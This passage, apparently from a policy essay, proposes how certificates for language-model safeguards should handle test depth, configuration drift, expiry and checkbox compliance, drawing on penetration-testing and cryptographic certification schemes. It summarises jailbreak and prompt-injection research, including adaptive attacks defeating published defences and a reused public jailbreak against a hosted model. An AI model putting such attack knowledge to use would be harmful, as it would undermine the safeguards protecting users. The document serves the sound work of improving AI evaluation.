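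The level must also say whether the attacks adapt to the system, which matters more than almost anything else. It must also say when the testers may stop, because a developer could otherwise repeat a test until it gets a clean result. Suppose a model has a universal jailbreak that a 40-hour test misses 30% of the time. If the developer runs five independent tests, there is an 83% chance that at least one will miss it. The developer could then publish only that test without stating anything false. A stopping rule should fix the number of hours beforehand and require the developer to report every round, including those that led to repairs.

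### What penetration-testing standards fix

In a penetration test, an organisation hires people to attack its own computer systems. NIST describes the method in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), usually called SP 800-115. Testers plan, gather information, attack and report. The method is adaptive because testers go back to gathering information whenever an attack gives them new access. Before the test, both sides agree on rules of engagement, which cover the systems, dates and techniques allowed. NIST sets no minimum length, so a two-day test and a two-month test can both follow the guide.

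The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which a group of practitioners began writing in 2009, goes into more detail. It has seven stages, from the first talks with the client to the final report, and it grades information gathering. At the lowest grade, suited to a client who mainly wants to comply with a rule, testers can rely almost entirely on automated tools. The highest grade requires a great deal of manual analysis and imitates the preparation of a state-sponsored attacker. PTES leaves testers to estimate the time needed, though it advises them to add 20%.

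OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, defines its levels by coverage instead. Version 5.0 of its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), released in 2025, lists about 350 security requirements for web applications. Level 1 includes about 20% of them, Level 2 adds roughly another 50%, and Level 3 adds the rest. Two assessors working at Level 2 will therefore check the same requirements, though one may spend an hour on a requirement that takes the other a day. The previous version warned that Level 1 was the only level testers could check entirely by attacking from outside. The higher levels also required source code, documentation and conversations with the developers.

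The strictest rules apply to European finance. In 2018, the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing banks and other financial institutions with realistic attacks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the more important firms to undergo similar tests, normally every three years. Specialists first study who might attack the firm and how, and a small control team inside the firm chooses at least three scenarios from their work. The testers then attack live systems for at least 12 weeks, while the staff who defend those systems are unaware of the test. An outside testing team needs a manager with five years of relevant experience and at least two more testers with two years each.

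| Standard | What it fixes | What it leaves to the testers and client |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-115 | The phases of a test and the matters to agree on beforehand | Hours, access, coverage and skill |
| PTES | Seven stages of work and three grades of information gathering | Hours, targets and when to stop |
| ASVS | The requirements to check at each level | Effort spent on each requirement and the assessor's skill |
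| TIBER-EU and DORA | Live systems, scenarios based on intelligence and, under DORA, at least 12 weeks of attack and minimum experience | The choice of scenarios and techniques, and how many hours the team works in those weeks |

DORA's rules also allow the control team to give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as access they failed to obtain themselves, so that they can test the defences further in. Testers of language models need something similar, because a team that spends all its time failing to get past Fable 5's classifiers learns nothing about how the model would behave if somebody else got past them. The developer could switch the classifiers off for the last part of the test, as long as the report lists those results separately.

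Testing live systems without warning the defenders would also be worthwhile. A team whose accounts the developer has exempted from bans cannot tell whether the account monitoring works. A secret test could show how many of the team's accounts the developer detected and how far each one got before being detected.

A certificate could not copy these financial tests unchanged, because nobody passes or fails them. The firm has to produce a plan for repairing the weaknesses, and the authority attests that the test met the requirements. A bank whose testers reached every critical system gets the same attestation as a bank whose testers failed to get in. This makes sense for a supervisor who wants firms to learn from honest tests, but a buyer comparing two language models also needs the results.

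### Known attacks and adaptive attacks

MLCommons, an industry consortium, released a draft jailbreak benchmark in October 2025 that shows how much a test can achieve with little depth. According to *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), testers first give a model 1,200 requests covering 12 kinds of harm and record how often it answers acceptably. They then rewrite every request using each of a set of publicly known tactics, apparently 19, and count again, which makes about 22,800 attacks per model. Each attack is a single message in English, and the model's replies don't affect later attacks.

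Even these attacks cut the share of acceptable answers from 79.9% to 60.1% across 39 models that anyone can download. On a five-grade scale, 29 models dropped by one grade and six by two. No model scored better under attack.

The size of the drop is uncertain because of the automated judge. In a check against known answers, the judge missed 17.1% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones. If those error rates held throughout the attack phase, a true rate of harmful answers of only 19% would have been enough to produce the 40% that the judge reported:

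0.829 × 19% + 0.297 × 81% ≈ 40%

The judge's error rates must have been different before the attacks. It flagged only 20.1% of answers to the original requests, but at the same error rates it would have flagged 29.7% even if every answer had been acceptable. So part of the apparent drop may come from the judge wrongly flagging more acceptable answers when a request contains an attack. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is not accurate enough for a finished benchmark, but argue that it is stable enough to compare models.

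The result also depends on which tactics the testers include. The benchmark gives each tactic the same weight, so adding a weak one improves every model's score. Two tactics caused much of the damage, and one caused almost none. Goel and colleagues say the grades do not measure risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026, according to *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, but in June its website still listed the draft.

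Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on the 12 published defences mentioned earlier, choosing a method that seemed likely to beat each one. Some methods used a program that revised its attempts based on the results. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Against a third, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters (separate programs that look for malicious text) failed against 71% of attacks. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in the contest, taken together, succeeded every time. Most of these defences could have qualified for a level that accepted static testing.

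This evidence has limits when applied to a product like Fable 5. Only two of the 12 defences were aimed mainly at jailbreaks, though both failed at least 96% of the time. Most of the others were meant to stop prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads. The researchers mainly tested each defence separately, whereas a large developer combines several and monitors user accounts. They also allowed themselves plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their results justify requiring adaptive tests at every level above the lowest, but do not predict how long a well-protected commercial model would resist attack.

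Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks fall between static and adaptive testing. The company collects attacks from its public contests, where people adapt them to the models they are attacking, and later uses such attacks to test new releases. These attacks are static when reused because they were adapted to earlier models, but they are still likely to be stronger than tactics that have been public for years. The benchmarks include both single messages and conversations of several messages.

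For requests about biological weapons, Gray Swan reports a 2.9% chance of a break within one attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for the related GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. In the November contest, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The contest's figures include every clumsy first try by a beginner, so they don't show that GPT-6.1 Terra is safer than GPT-6.2 Astra.

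| | MLCommons draft benchmark | Gray Swan misuse benchmarks | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Publicly known tactics | Attacks collected in contests | Developed against each defence |
| Length | One message | One or several messages | As many attempts as needed |
| Reported figure | Drop in the share of acceptable answers | Chance of a break within one attempt | Share of attacks that succeed |
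| Best use | Cheap check for known weaknesses | Comparing new releases | Trying to refute a strong claim |

Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, argues that single-message benchmarks such as MLCommons' systematically understate the danger from people who keep trying. It suggests manually reviewing any model whose results on single-message and multi-message tests differ by more than 15 percentage points. A standard could use a similar rule to decide which models need deeper testing. If a model does much worse against multi-message attacks, its single-message score is misleading and the developer should not be allowed to rely on it.

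### What developers disclose

Buyers usually learn how a developer tested its safeguards by reading the launch announcement or the system card, a document that accompanies a new model. These sources describe testing in very different terms.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, reports internal and external jailbreak testing, automated attacks using the company's latest tools, and regression tests, which check that old jailbreaks no longer work. The card concludes that the model is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports separately that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

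The share of requests that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. This could reflect much better safeguards or only better defences against the particular attacks in the set. If most of those attacks came from earlier rounds of testing, OpenAI could already have trained the model against them. An outsider could tell the difference by developing new attacks on Astra for a fixed number of hours and comparing the results.

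Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the top grade on the company's severity scale, so there could still be any number of jailbreaks at lower grades. The launch of the model's predecessor relied on a different claim, that there was no universal jailbreak. The two claims don't show whether the safeguards improved, because a jailbreak can be universal without being critical, or the reverse.

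People can disagree about whether an attack succeeded, so a disclosure should include the testers' definition of success. Soon after Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

| Model | Reported testing and outcome | Needed to compare it with another model |
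|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Internal and external red teams, and over 1,000 hours of bug bounty; no universal jailbreak | Hours per tester, their skill, and the number of narrow jailbreaks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No evidence of a critical jailbreak | Effort behind the search, and the number of jailbreaks at lower grades |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal, external and automated testing; 91.5% refusals on cyber jailbreak evaluations | Source of the attacks, attempts allowed per request, and whether the attacks adapted to Astra |
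| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | UK AI Security Institute, May to August 2025; more than a dozen vulnerability reports | Total hours, and what the testers could still do after the repairs |

The last row comes from OpenAI's account of its work with the UK institute. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI set up special configurations to let the institute test particular parts of the safeguards. The testing was deep, with inside help and repeated attempts. But it was also a joint effort to repair the product, and the number of reports mostly shows that the collaboration was productive, so a developer with a dozen reported vulnerabilities may well have safer models than one with none.

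Developers can be more exact. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a test of how much Claude Mythos 5.2 helps biologists. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. These are opinions and estimates, but they give readers the number of participants and specific lengths of time.

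A disclosure about safeguards could take the same form. For example, a developer might report that 12 outside testers, all of whom had previously broken a reference model, each spent 40 hours trying to get the model to help with cyberattacks. The report could add that they used ordinary accounts and had a written description of the classifiers. It could also say that this was the third round of testing, after the developer had fixed faults found in the first two, and that three testers found a narrow jailbreak and none found a universal one. These details fit in a paragraph and reveal nothing that would help an attacker.

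### Fourteen years of missed chances

Deeper testing might still not be enough. In September 2024 Thomas Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, published EUCLEAK, a flaw in the cryptographic software of Infineon chips. The chips protect products such as the YubiKey, a small device people use to log in to accounts. Someone who had an affected device and about $11,000 of equipment could extract a secret key and clone the device. Owners of older YubiKeys could not fix the flaw because the device's software cannot be updated.

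Roche found that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. Evaluators assessed most types of chip against AVA_VAN.5, the highest level, but used the less demanding AVA_VAN.4 for the security chips in computers, so it is slightly too strong to say, as people often do, that all of these evaluations were at the highest level. Both levels are far more demanding than any testing of a language model in a formal scheme so far.

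The formula for tests that find nothing puts an upper bound of about 4% on the chance that an 81st evaluation would have found the flaw, if all the evaluations were independent and equally likely to find it. They were probably not independent, because manufacturers reuse software from one chip to the next and Common Criteria lets evaluators rely on earlier results for parts that have not changed. If the 80 evaluations amounted to only ten fresh examinations of the faulty code, the bound rises to about 26%, so another fresh examination might have had a fair chance of finding the flaw, although the next ordinary evaluation would have relied on the same earlier results.

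Most of the parameters of depth were already high. Evaluators at these levels see the design and usually the source code, while Roche had to work out from the outside how the software behaved. The evaluators also had specialised laboratories and skilled staff. They probably lacked a reason to look closely at that particular step in the calculation. Laboratories begin with published attacks, and spending extra weeks on those will not reveal a weakness that resembles none of them.

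A level should still require deep testing, because the evaluations may have removed many other flaws, but EUCLEAK suggests that it should also require some variety. Testers who have not seen earlier test plans could spend part of the time, perhaps a fifth, on targets they choose themselves, and the developer could bring in a new team for each major version. The same applies to language models, because a company's own red team can easily spend a thousand hours varying attacks it already knows.

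Free exploration makes tests harder to compare, because two teams with the same hours may look in different places. A standard could separate free exploration from a fixed programme of tests. Every model would face the same fixed programme, so those results could be compared, and findings from the free hours could lower a model's grade but not raise it.

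## What exactly was tested, and how long the result holds

Testers examine a product on a particular day, but buyers use whatever version the developer is running months later. Anthropic added a new classifier to Claude Fable 5 about three weeks after launch, so the tests it cited at launch don't cover the current version. An assurance level has to specify what the testers examined and when their result stops applying. FIPS 140 validation, the US and Canadian scheme for encryption products, is the clearest attempt to do both, though it has had problems.

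### How FIPS 140 fixes an object and a date

Until the mid-1990s, each government office had to judge encryption products for itself. The US and Canadian governments announced a joint validation programme in July 1995, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024).

A vendor first draws the cryptographic boundary, and everything inside it is the module. The vendor then hires an accredited laboratory to test only the module. In the automatic part of the testing, the laboratory gives the module set inputs and compares its outputs with the correct answers. Geomys, the firm behind the encryption module for the Go programming language, reports that its algorithm certificate has 3,366 rows because it covers so many algorithms and operating environments. The laboratory also checks the module's design and documents. Government reviewers then question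 the laboratory about its report until they are satisfied.

The resulting certificate is narrow. The Go module's entry in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), an online register the agency keeps up to date, lists an overall level of 1 and an expiry date of November 12, 2031. The certificate applies only when the module runs in its approved mode, and it gives no assurance about keys loaded from outside. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, adds that running a module on an operating system the laboratory did not test takes it outside the tested configuration. Buyers often overlook such limits. Zorz (2026), in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, describes certification as evidence about one version and configuration, not about whether a product is secure today.

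NIST introduced a five-year limit on certificates in 2017. When a certificate expires, NIST moves it to a historical list. Federal agencies may then keep the module in existing systems at their own risk, but should not buy it for new ones. If NIST revokes a certificate, agencies must stop using the module.

An expiry date can change a product's status even if the product stays the same. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that certificates under FIPS 140-2, the standard that FIPS 140-3 replaced, moved to the historical list on September 21, 2026. After that day, agencies could no longer choose these modules for new systems, though nobody had altered the modules' code or found a flaw in them. In April, while both standards were in force, NIST counted more than 1,000 active modules. Hurst's collection of FIPS 140-3 records contained 854 in December, so buyers probably had less choice,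 but still plenty. They had far fewer options for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, since only 23 of the 854 records covered either of the two main standards for it.

### Slow validation and old code

OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released its first version with the new quantum-resistant algorithms in April 2025. Hurst notes that the certificate followed about 19 months later, in November 2026. The Go module had completed its algorithm and functional testing by February 2026 but, judging by its expiry date, received its certificate only in November. The security company SafeLogic submitted a module on May 19 and expected a certificate by the end of the year, according to its *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Enters CMVP Queue* (2026). Reviewers and the laboratory were still resolving comments on the module at the end of November.

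The queue has shortened. Lawlor (2025), of the testing firm Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025, when the programme aimed to clear the queue by mid-2026. NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed 181 on November 30, 2026. Only 13 of the 172 modules it names were waiting for a reviewer to start, and nine of those had reached that stage since late October. Most of the others were under review or in rounds of questions, so vendors now wait mostly during those stages.

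Delays do the most damage when somebody finds a flaw. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated December 2026) explains that the original version keeps its validation but the repaired version has none, because no laboratory has tested the new code. The programme's overview page, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, tells federal agencies to treat unvalidated encryption as no protection. An agency that installs the repair is therefore officially leaving its data unprotected, while one that waits remains compliant but vulnerable. NIST strongly recommends patching first and seeking validation afterwards, but leaves the decision to each agency.

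Many vendors seem to avoid the problem by changing nothing. *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a post on Hurst's blog Unmitigated Risk, reports that 324 of 415 modules (78%) had no recorded update after validation. This does not prove neglect, because the sample came from recent validations and some modules may have needed no repairs. In a comment on the post, Peter Hesse blames the rules. He says a vendor that changes the code faces a large bill and a wait of a year or more, so leaving a bug alone is cheaper.

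The programme has tried several remedies. According to Thales' *Reconciling Vulnerability Responses within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* (2018), an industry group took two years to develop a faster route for fixing publicly listed vulnerabilities, which vendors have been able to use since May 2018. It is hard to judge how well this works because NIST's public list leaves out submissions that only update an existing certificate. For other changes, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) lets a vendor submit an update instead of a new product if it has changed less than 30% of the module in each of several security categories. These updates still join the same queue as new products.

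In June 2024 NIST also began issuing interim certificates, which last two years and rely more on the laboratory's report. NIST credits them with greatly speeding up its work, but Lawlor found that they did little to shorten the wait. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), from the testing laboratory atsec, also describes them as giving "reduced assurance". NIST is now trying to automate more of the process, and had a demonstration server running by May 2025, according to atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* (2026). The shorter queue suggests that these efforts have helped, but the programme is still far too slow for a product that changes every month.

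### Flaws on both sides of the boundary

In January 2010 the German security firm SySS showed that it could unlock encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. The drives had FIPS 140-2 certificates at Level 2, and their encryption was sound. But a program on the user's computer, outside the validated module, checked the password and then sent the drive an unlock signal that was the same whatever the password was. Kingston recalled its drives, and the other two companies issued updates. The certificates were accurate about the module, but a buyer who saw "Level 2" on the packaging would naturally have assumed that it covered the password check.

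The boundary still leaves out important code. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* describes several validated modules that rely on U-Boot, a program that starts a device and sometimes checks that its software is genuine. Binarly, a security firm that Hurst advises, found flaws in that check. The public records may identify a vendor's version of U-Boot but don't show which fixes it includes.

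A wider boundary would not have prevented ROCA, a flaw announced in October 2017 by a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. Software on Infineon security chips generated encryption keys with a hidden pattern that let attackers work out a secret key from its public key. The chips had Common Criteria certificates, and *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (808bits, 2026) lists ROCA among the flaws that reached customers in FIPS-validated modules. Comparing outputs with correct answers works well for testing encryption, because each input and key should give a predictable result. But a key generator should produce unpredictable numbers, so there is no single right answer to check, and keys with a hidden pattern still encrypt and decrypt correctly.

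Manufacturers then spread the flaw by reusing the chips and their certificates. A company that builds an identity card around a certified chip can rely on the chip's certificate, so its own evaluators concentrate on what the company has added. This saves money, but nobody looks at the shared part again. The weak keys ended up in laptops, login devices and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, and Estonia had to suspend the cards' digital certificates. FIPS 140 has a similar shortcut called rebranding, in which a vendor gets a certificate in its own name for another company's unchanged module, so many certificates can rest on one examination. OpenSSL now offers rebranding for its new certificate.

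Reuse is safer if the scheme tracks it. Under NIST's rules, when a module moves to the historical list, the modules that depend on it move too. A scheme for language models would need a similar rule, because thousands of products can share one underlying model.

### A language model as the target of evaluation

An encryption module is a fixed piece of software or hardware, but a deployed language model has at least six parts, and the developer can change any of them within a week without telling its customers.

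| Part | What a certificate should record | A change that could invalidate the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | A digital fingerprint of the files | Further training that makes the model more willing to help |
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions | The text or its fingerprint | A new instruction to refuse less often |
| Classifiers | Versions and the scores at which they block a request | A higher blocking score, to reduce false alarms |
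| Routing | Which model answers which requests | Sending some requests to a cheaper model that nobody tested |
| Tools | What the model can search, run or control | Access to a web browser |
| Account rules | Identity checks, bans and exemptions | A free trial that requires only an email address |

Configuration drift is the gradual departure of a running system from its tested setup. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and that changes in how people use a system can also make them out of date. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically if one of those assumptions stops being true. SecureBio found a sudden rise in the share of harmless biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered, which shows how quickly a finding could go out of date. The change probably helped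 biologists, but a certificate from October might no longer have described the safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review major events such as a new release or serious incident when they happen, and use automated monitoring for the parts that change fastest.

Customers of a hosted model cannot check the fingerprints themselves, because only the developer can see what is running. An auditor could inspect the developer's log of changes. The developer could also attach a configuration number to every answer, much as a FIPS 140-3 module must be able to report its version. If the developer reported the number honestly, customers would at least know when something had changed.

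### Agents and released weights

A good result for a chat product is weak evidence about an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. An agent that reads web pages is exposed to prompt injection, which can't be detected by a test that uses only typed requests. A user could also spread a harmful project over fifty steps that each look innocent. Owotogbe and colleagues note that robustness failures can come from interactions between components, so testing the model alone may not be enough. The practitioners they surveyed also added a requirement that their literature review had not found, about components and suppliers outside the developer's control.

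A chat product's failures are more likely than its passes to carry over to an agent with the same model and classifiers. If a jailbreak makes the chat product write a working exploit, the agent will probably write it too, and may be able to run it. A certificate should therefore list chat and agent results separately and name the tools the testers gave the agent.

The gap is even wider between a hosted model and its released weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's classifiers, system prompt or account rules, and can train the model to refuse less. A failed attack on the hosted version is therefore almost no evidence about how the downloaded version will behave.

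Success against a hosted version is more informative. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with public weights, through DeepSeek's own hosted service. The model refused every direct harmful request, but their three attacks worked 98% to 100% of the time. The quickest took about 15 minutes, because a public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged. DeepSeek could block that jailbreak on its own service, but it cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

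One advantage of released weights for an evaluator is that a given set of files never changes. A fingerprint identifies the files permanently, and another laboratory can repeat the test years later. But attacks improve, so the grade should only stay the same or fall. A company that runs the same weights with its own classifiers would need a separate certificate for its service.

### Rules for keeping a result valid

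An expiry date is the easiest rule to administer. It also accounts for attackers getting better while the product stays the same, which tracking changes would miss. The five years that FIPS 140 allows would be far too long for a language model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 three months after Fable 5, so even a one-year certificate could outlast its product. Six months seems more reasonable, and would mainly affect older models that stay on sale. An expiry date has little effect on how quickly developers make repairs, since it arrives whether or not they have fixed anything, but renewing the certificate would mean paying for new expert tests.

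Requiring a new test after every significant change would protect buyers better but cost much more. "Significant" is also hard to define. One new sentence in a system prompt would hardly count under a measure like the 30% rule, yet it could affect how the model handles every request. The greater danger is that developers would delay repairs, as encryption vendors seem to do. A developer that learned of a jailbreak would have to choose between fixing it and keeping its grade. The scheme could avoid this by letting developers install a repair immediately and keep the grade for 30 days while somebody tests it.

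Common Criteria has a procedure for changed products called assurance continuity. The developer writes an analysis of its changes and their effect on security. If the certifying body agrees that the change is minor, it extends the certificate without a new evaluation. After a major change, a laboratory evaluates the product again but can reuse earlier results for the parts that the change did not affect. Reusing results is much cheaper than starting over, and minor repairs can be approved quickly.

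The procedure relies on the developer being able to predict what a change will affect. An engineer can often show that a new screen layout doesn't affect a firewall's rules, but nobody can show by reasoning alone that another week of training won't change a model's refusals. An analysis for a language model would therefore have to include measurements from before and after the change.

Continuous retesting could supply those measurements cheaply. FAR.AI's cost figures imply about 28 cents per attempt, so 1,000 attempts a week would cost less than $15,000 a year. Suppose 1% of the attacks normally succeed, or about ten a week. A rise to 3% would produce about 30 successes, far more than chance would explain, but a rise to 1.3% would add only three, which would be lost in the normal weekly variation. Retesting does not delay repairs, because it can run after they are in place. But it cannot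 take the place of expert testing, because it relies on known attacks, which the tester would have to keep secret and replace regularly.

The scheme also needs a rule for serious jailbreaks discovered while a certificate is in force. When NIST learns of a flaw in a validated cryptographic module, it investigates with its Canadian partner and the laboratory. The two governments can then revoke the certificate, add a warning or do nothing. They may leave the certificate active while the vendor prepares a fix, and they consider whether the vendor itself reported the flaw.

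Suspending a certificate is easy for the scheme but can hurt customers. If their contracts required a graded model, they could lose access overnight, as Fable 5's users did in June. Immediate suspension would give developers a strong reason to repair jailbreaks quickly, but also a reason to hide them or dispute their severity. I would add a public warning at once and suspend the grade only if the jailbreak was still unrepaired after two weeks, except in the most dangerous cases. Testers should try to get around the repair before the scheme removes the warning.

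Because no single rule is enough, a certificate could combine a six-month limit on expert test results, weekly automated tests, a grace period for repairs, and suspension if jailbreaks remain unfixed. New weights or new tools would require new expert testing. Hesse complains that in NIST's lists, a module validated in 2019 and never changed since looks identical to one that has been patched eleven times. A certificate for a language model could avoid this by showing the date of the last expert test, the changes since then, and the latest automated results.

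## Checkbox compliance and who pays the tester

A developer could satisfy every condition on a certificate and still have poor safeguards. Checkbox compliance means meeting the letter of a standard without gaining the security it was meant to provide. For example, an office might require monthly password changes because an auditor checks for them, while half the staff keep the new password on a note stuck to the screen.

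Critics argue that certification encourages checkbox compliance. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which then has a reason to be lenient. The buyer sees only the certificate, so the vendor earns nothing for security beyond what the certificate requires. The vendor also knows the test in advance, so it puts its effort into passing. Each of these claims is plausible, but how true it is depends on the scheme.

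### How well the argument holds

Vendors choose and pay the laboratory under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140. Large retailers also hire their own assessors to check that they handle payment cards safely.

The best evidence that it matters who pays the tester comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was about 59%. For roughly half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report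 falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited began to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment. Security laboratories also work under closer supervision than Gujarat's auditors did. A government body reviews each Common Criteria evaluation before issuing a certificate, and a careless laboratory can lose its licence.

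Buyers can see more than the certificate. Common Criteria schemes normally publish the Security Target and a short report, although the laboratory's detailed findings stay confidential. Anyone could have read the assumptions behind the Windows 2000 certificate, but few buyers did, and publishing more documents would not have helped those who didn't.

Knowing a test in advance is sometimes harmless. A laboratory can check an encryption algorithm with fresh inputs, so the only practical way for a vendor to pass is to encrypt correctly. Advance knowledge is more of a problem for exams, because candidates can more easily pass them without having the skill being tested. In August 2020, somebody posted folders of notes to GitHub about the exams of CREST, which certifies penetration testers. The security company NCC Group acknowledged that some of the files were its own training material, and CREST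 opened an investigation. A candidate who had memorised accurate notes could have qualified without being able to break into an unfamiliar system.

A fixed set of jailbreaks is more like the exam than the encryption test, because a developer can train its model to refuse those particular prompts. Vendors focus on passing a test when that costs less than making the product secure, and it nearly always does when a language model is tested against a known list of attacks.

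### Card terminals that passed

In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) broke two popular terminals that shoppers use to insert a bank card and type a PIN, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both had passed official evaluations. Fraudsters with basic technical skills could have used the attack to record card details and PINs, then made fake cards to withdraw cash. With practice, the attack took minutes to set up. ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* reports that it should have cost $25,000 but required little more than a paperclip, a needle, some wire and ingenuity.

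Like a cost-to-jailbreak threshold, the $25,000 could cover only the attacks that somebody had thought of.

The researchers then struggled to find out what the certification had involved. Their summary, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, says that both devices were certified under Visa's scheme and that the Ingenico was also certified under Common Criteria. Visa and APACS, the British payments industry's trade body, had said that the devices went through Common Criteria evaluation. But Electronic Payments International reported that GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran Common Criteria in Britain, had not heard of the evaluation and denied that the devices were ever certified. Visa and APACS refused to release the evaluation report.

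Both accounts could be literally true, because a laboratory can evaluate a product using the Common Criteria method without submitting the result to the government for certification. If that happened here, the terminals benefited from the scheme's reputation without being subject to its supervision. Without the report, outsiders could not tell whether the evaluators had overlooked the attack, overestimated its cost or considered it out of scope.

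The follow-up article *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009) blamed both the design of the devices and the process that certified them. A scheme for language models could keep a public register and treat any model missing from it as uncertified, which would at least prevent arguments about certification status.

### Payment-card compliance

The card companies also have a standard for businesses that handle card data, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. Two months later, thieves used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to get into Target's network, then stole about 40 million card numbers. Target's security software raised alarms, but staff did not act on them in time. An assessor can easily confirm that a company has installed such software, but it is much harder to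 check whether staff will respond to its alarms on a busy weekend.

In 2009 a senior Visa executive gave the card industry's standard reply to such cases, that no breached company had yet turned out to be compliant when it was breached. Visa had just removed Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, from its list of compliant companies. Heartland had passed an assessment in 2008, the same year criminals were stealing card data from its network.

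The defence that breached companies were never really compliant makes the standard almost impossible to discredit. Investigators who look hard enough after a breach will usually find some broken rule. But nobody looks as hard at companies that haven't been breached, and many of them may be breaking the same rules.

The industry is right, though, that compliance can lapse quickly. Verizon, which carries out many of these assessments, reported in 2015 that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant when it checked them less than a year after they had passed. So when a certified company such as Target is breached, the certificate alone cannot show whether the standard was too weak, the assessor was careless or the company had stopped following the rules.

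If somebody breaks a certified model, its developer could make the same excuse by finding a small difference between the tested configuration and the live one and saying that the certificate never applied. To prevent this, the developer should have to report such differences when they arise, and should not be allowed to use any that it withheld as a defense.

### Reports that nobody may have earned

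Some compliance reports may involve no real assessment. In 2026 an anonymous group calling itself DeepDelver accused Delve, a compliance start-up once valued at about $300 million, of selling reports that were mostly fake. Delve helped companies obtain SOC 2 reports, which vendors show to customers as evidence that they protect data. The process usually takes six to twelve months, but Delve promised a result in days. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typing error.

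Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker. The start-up investor Y Combinator asked the company to leave its programme, citing a breakdown of trust, but the journalist Sebastian Hills describes the allegations as serious and still contested. The similarity of the reports is some evidence for the allegations but does not prove them. Such reports contain a lot of standard wording, so a template could spread the same typing error even if the auditors had done their work. Identical test results for companies with different systems would be much harder to explain.

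If the allegations are true, the case fits the critics' argument closely. A customer had asked for a SOC 2 report, the vendor wanted one quickly, and neither had much reason to find out how it was produced. No government body reviews each SOC 2 report the way one reviews each Common Criteria evaluation. Language models could make the problem worse, because they can write a plausible, individually worded test report in minutes. A supervisor could instead ask for a test's raw records, such as account logs, and compare them with the developer's own.

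### Whether certified products are safer

Failures of certified products attract attention, but the flaws that evaluators find usually stay private because vendors fix them before certification. An early NIST survey of FIPS 140 testing found security flaws in about half of the modules that laboratories examined. Most vendors presumably thought their modules were ready, since they were paying for the test.

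The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reached a similar view of Common Criteria in *Information Assurance* (2006). It reported that evaluations had uncovered flaws and led some vendors to improve how they developed software. It also found that evaluations took so long that products could be out of date by the end, and that too few evaluated products met agencies' needs. The programme had no good measures of its effectiveness, so the GAO could not say how large the benefits were.

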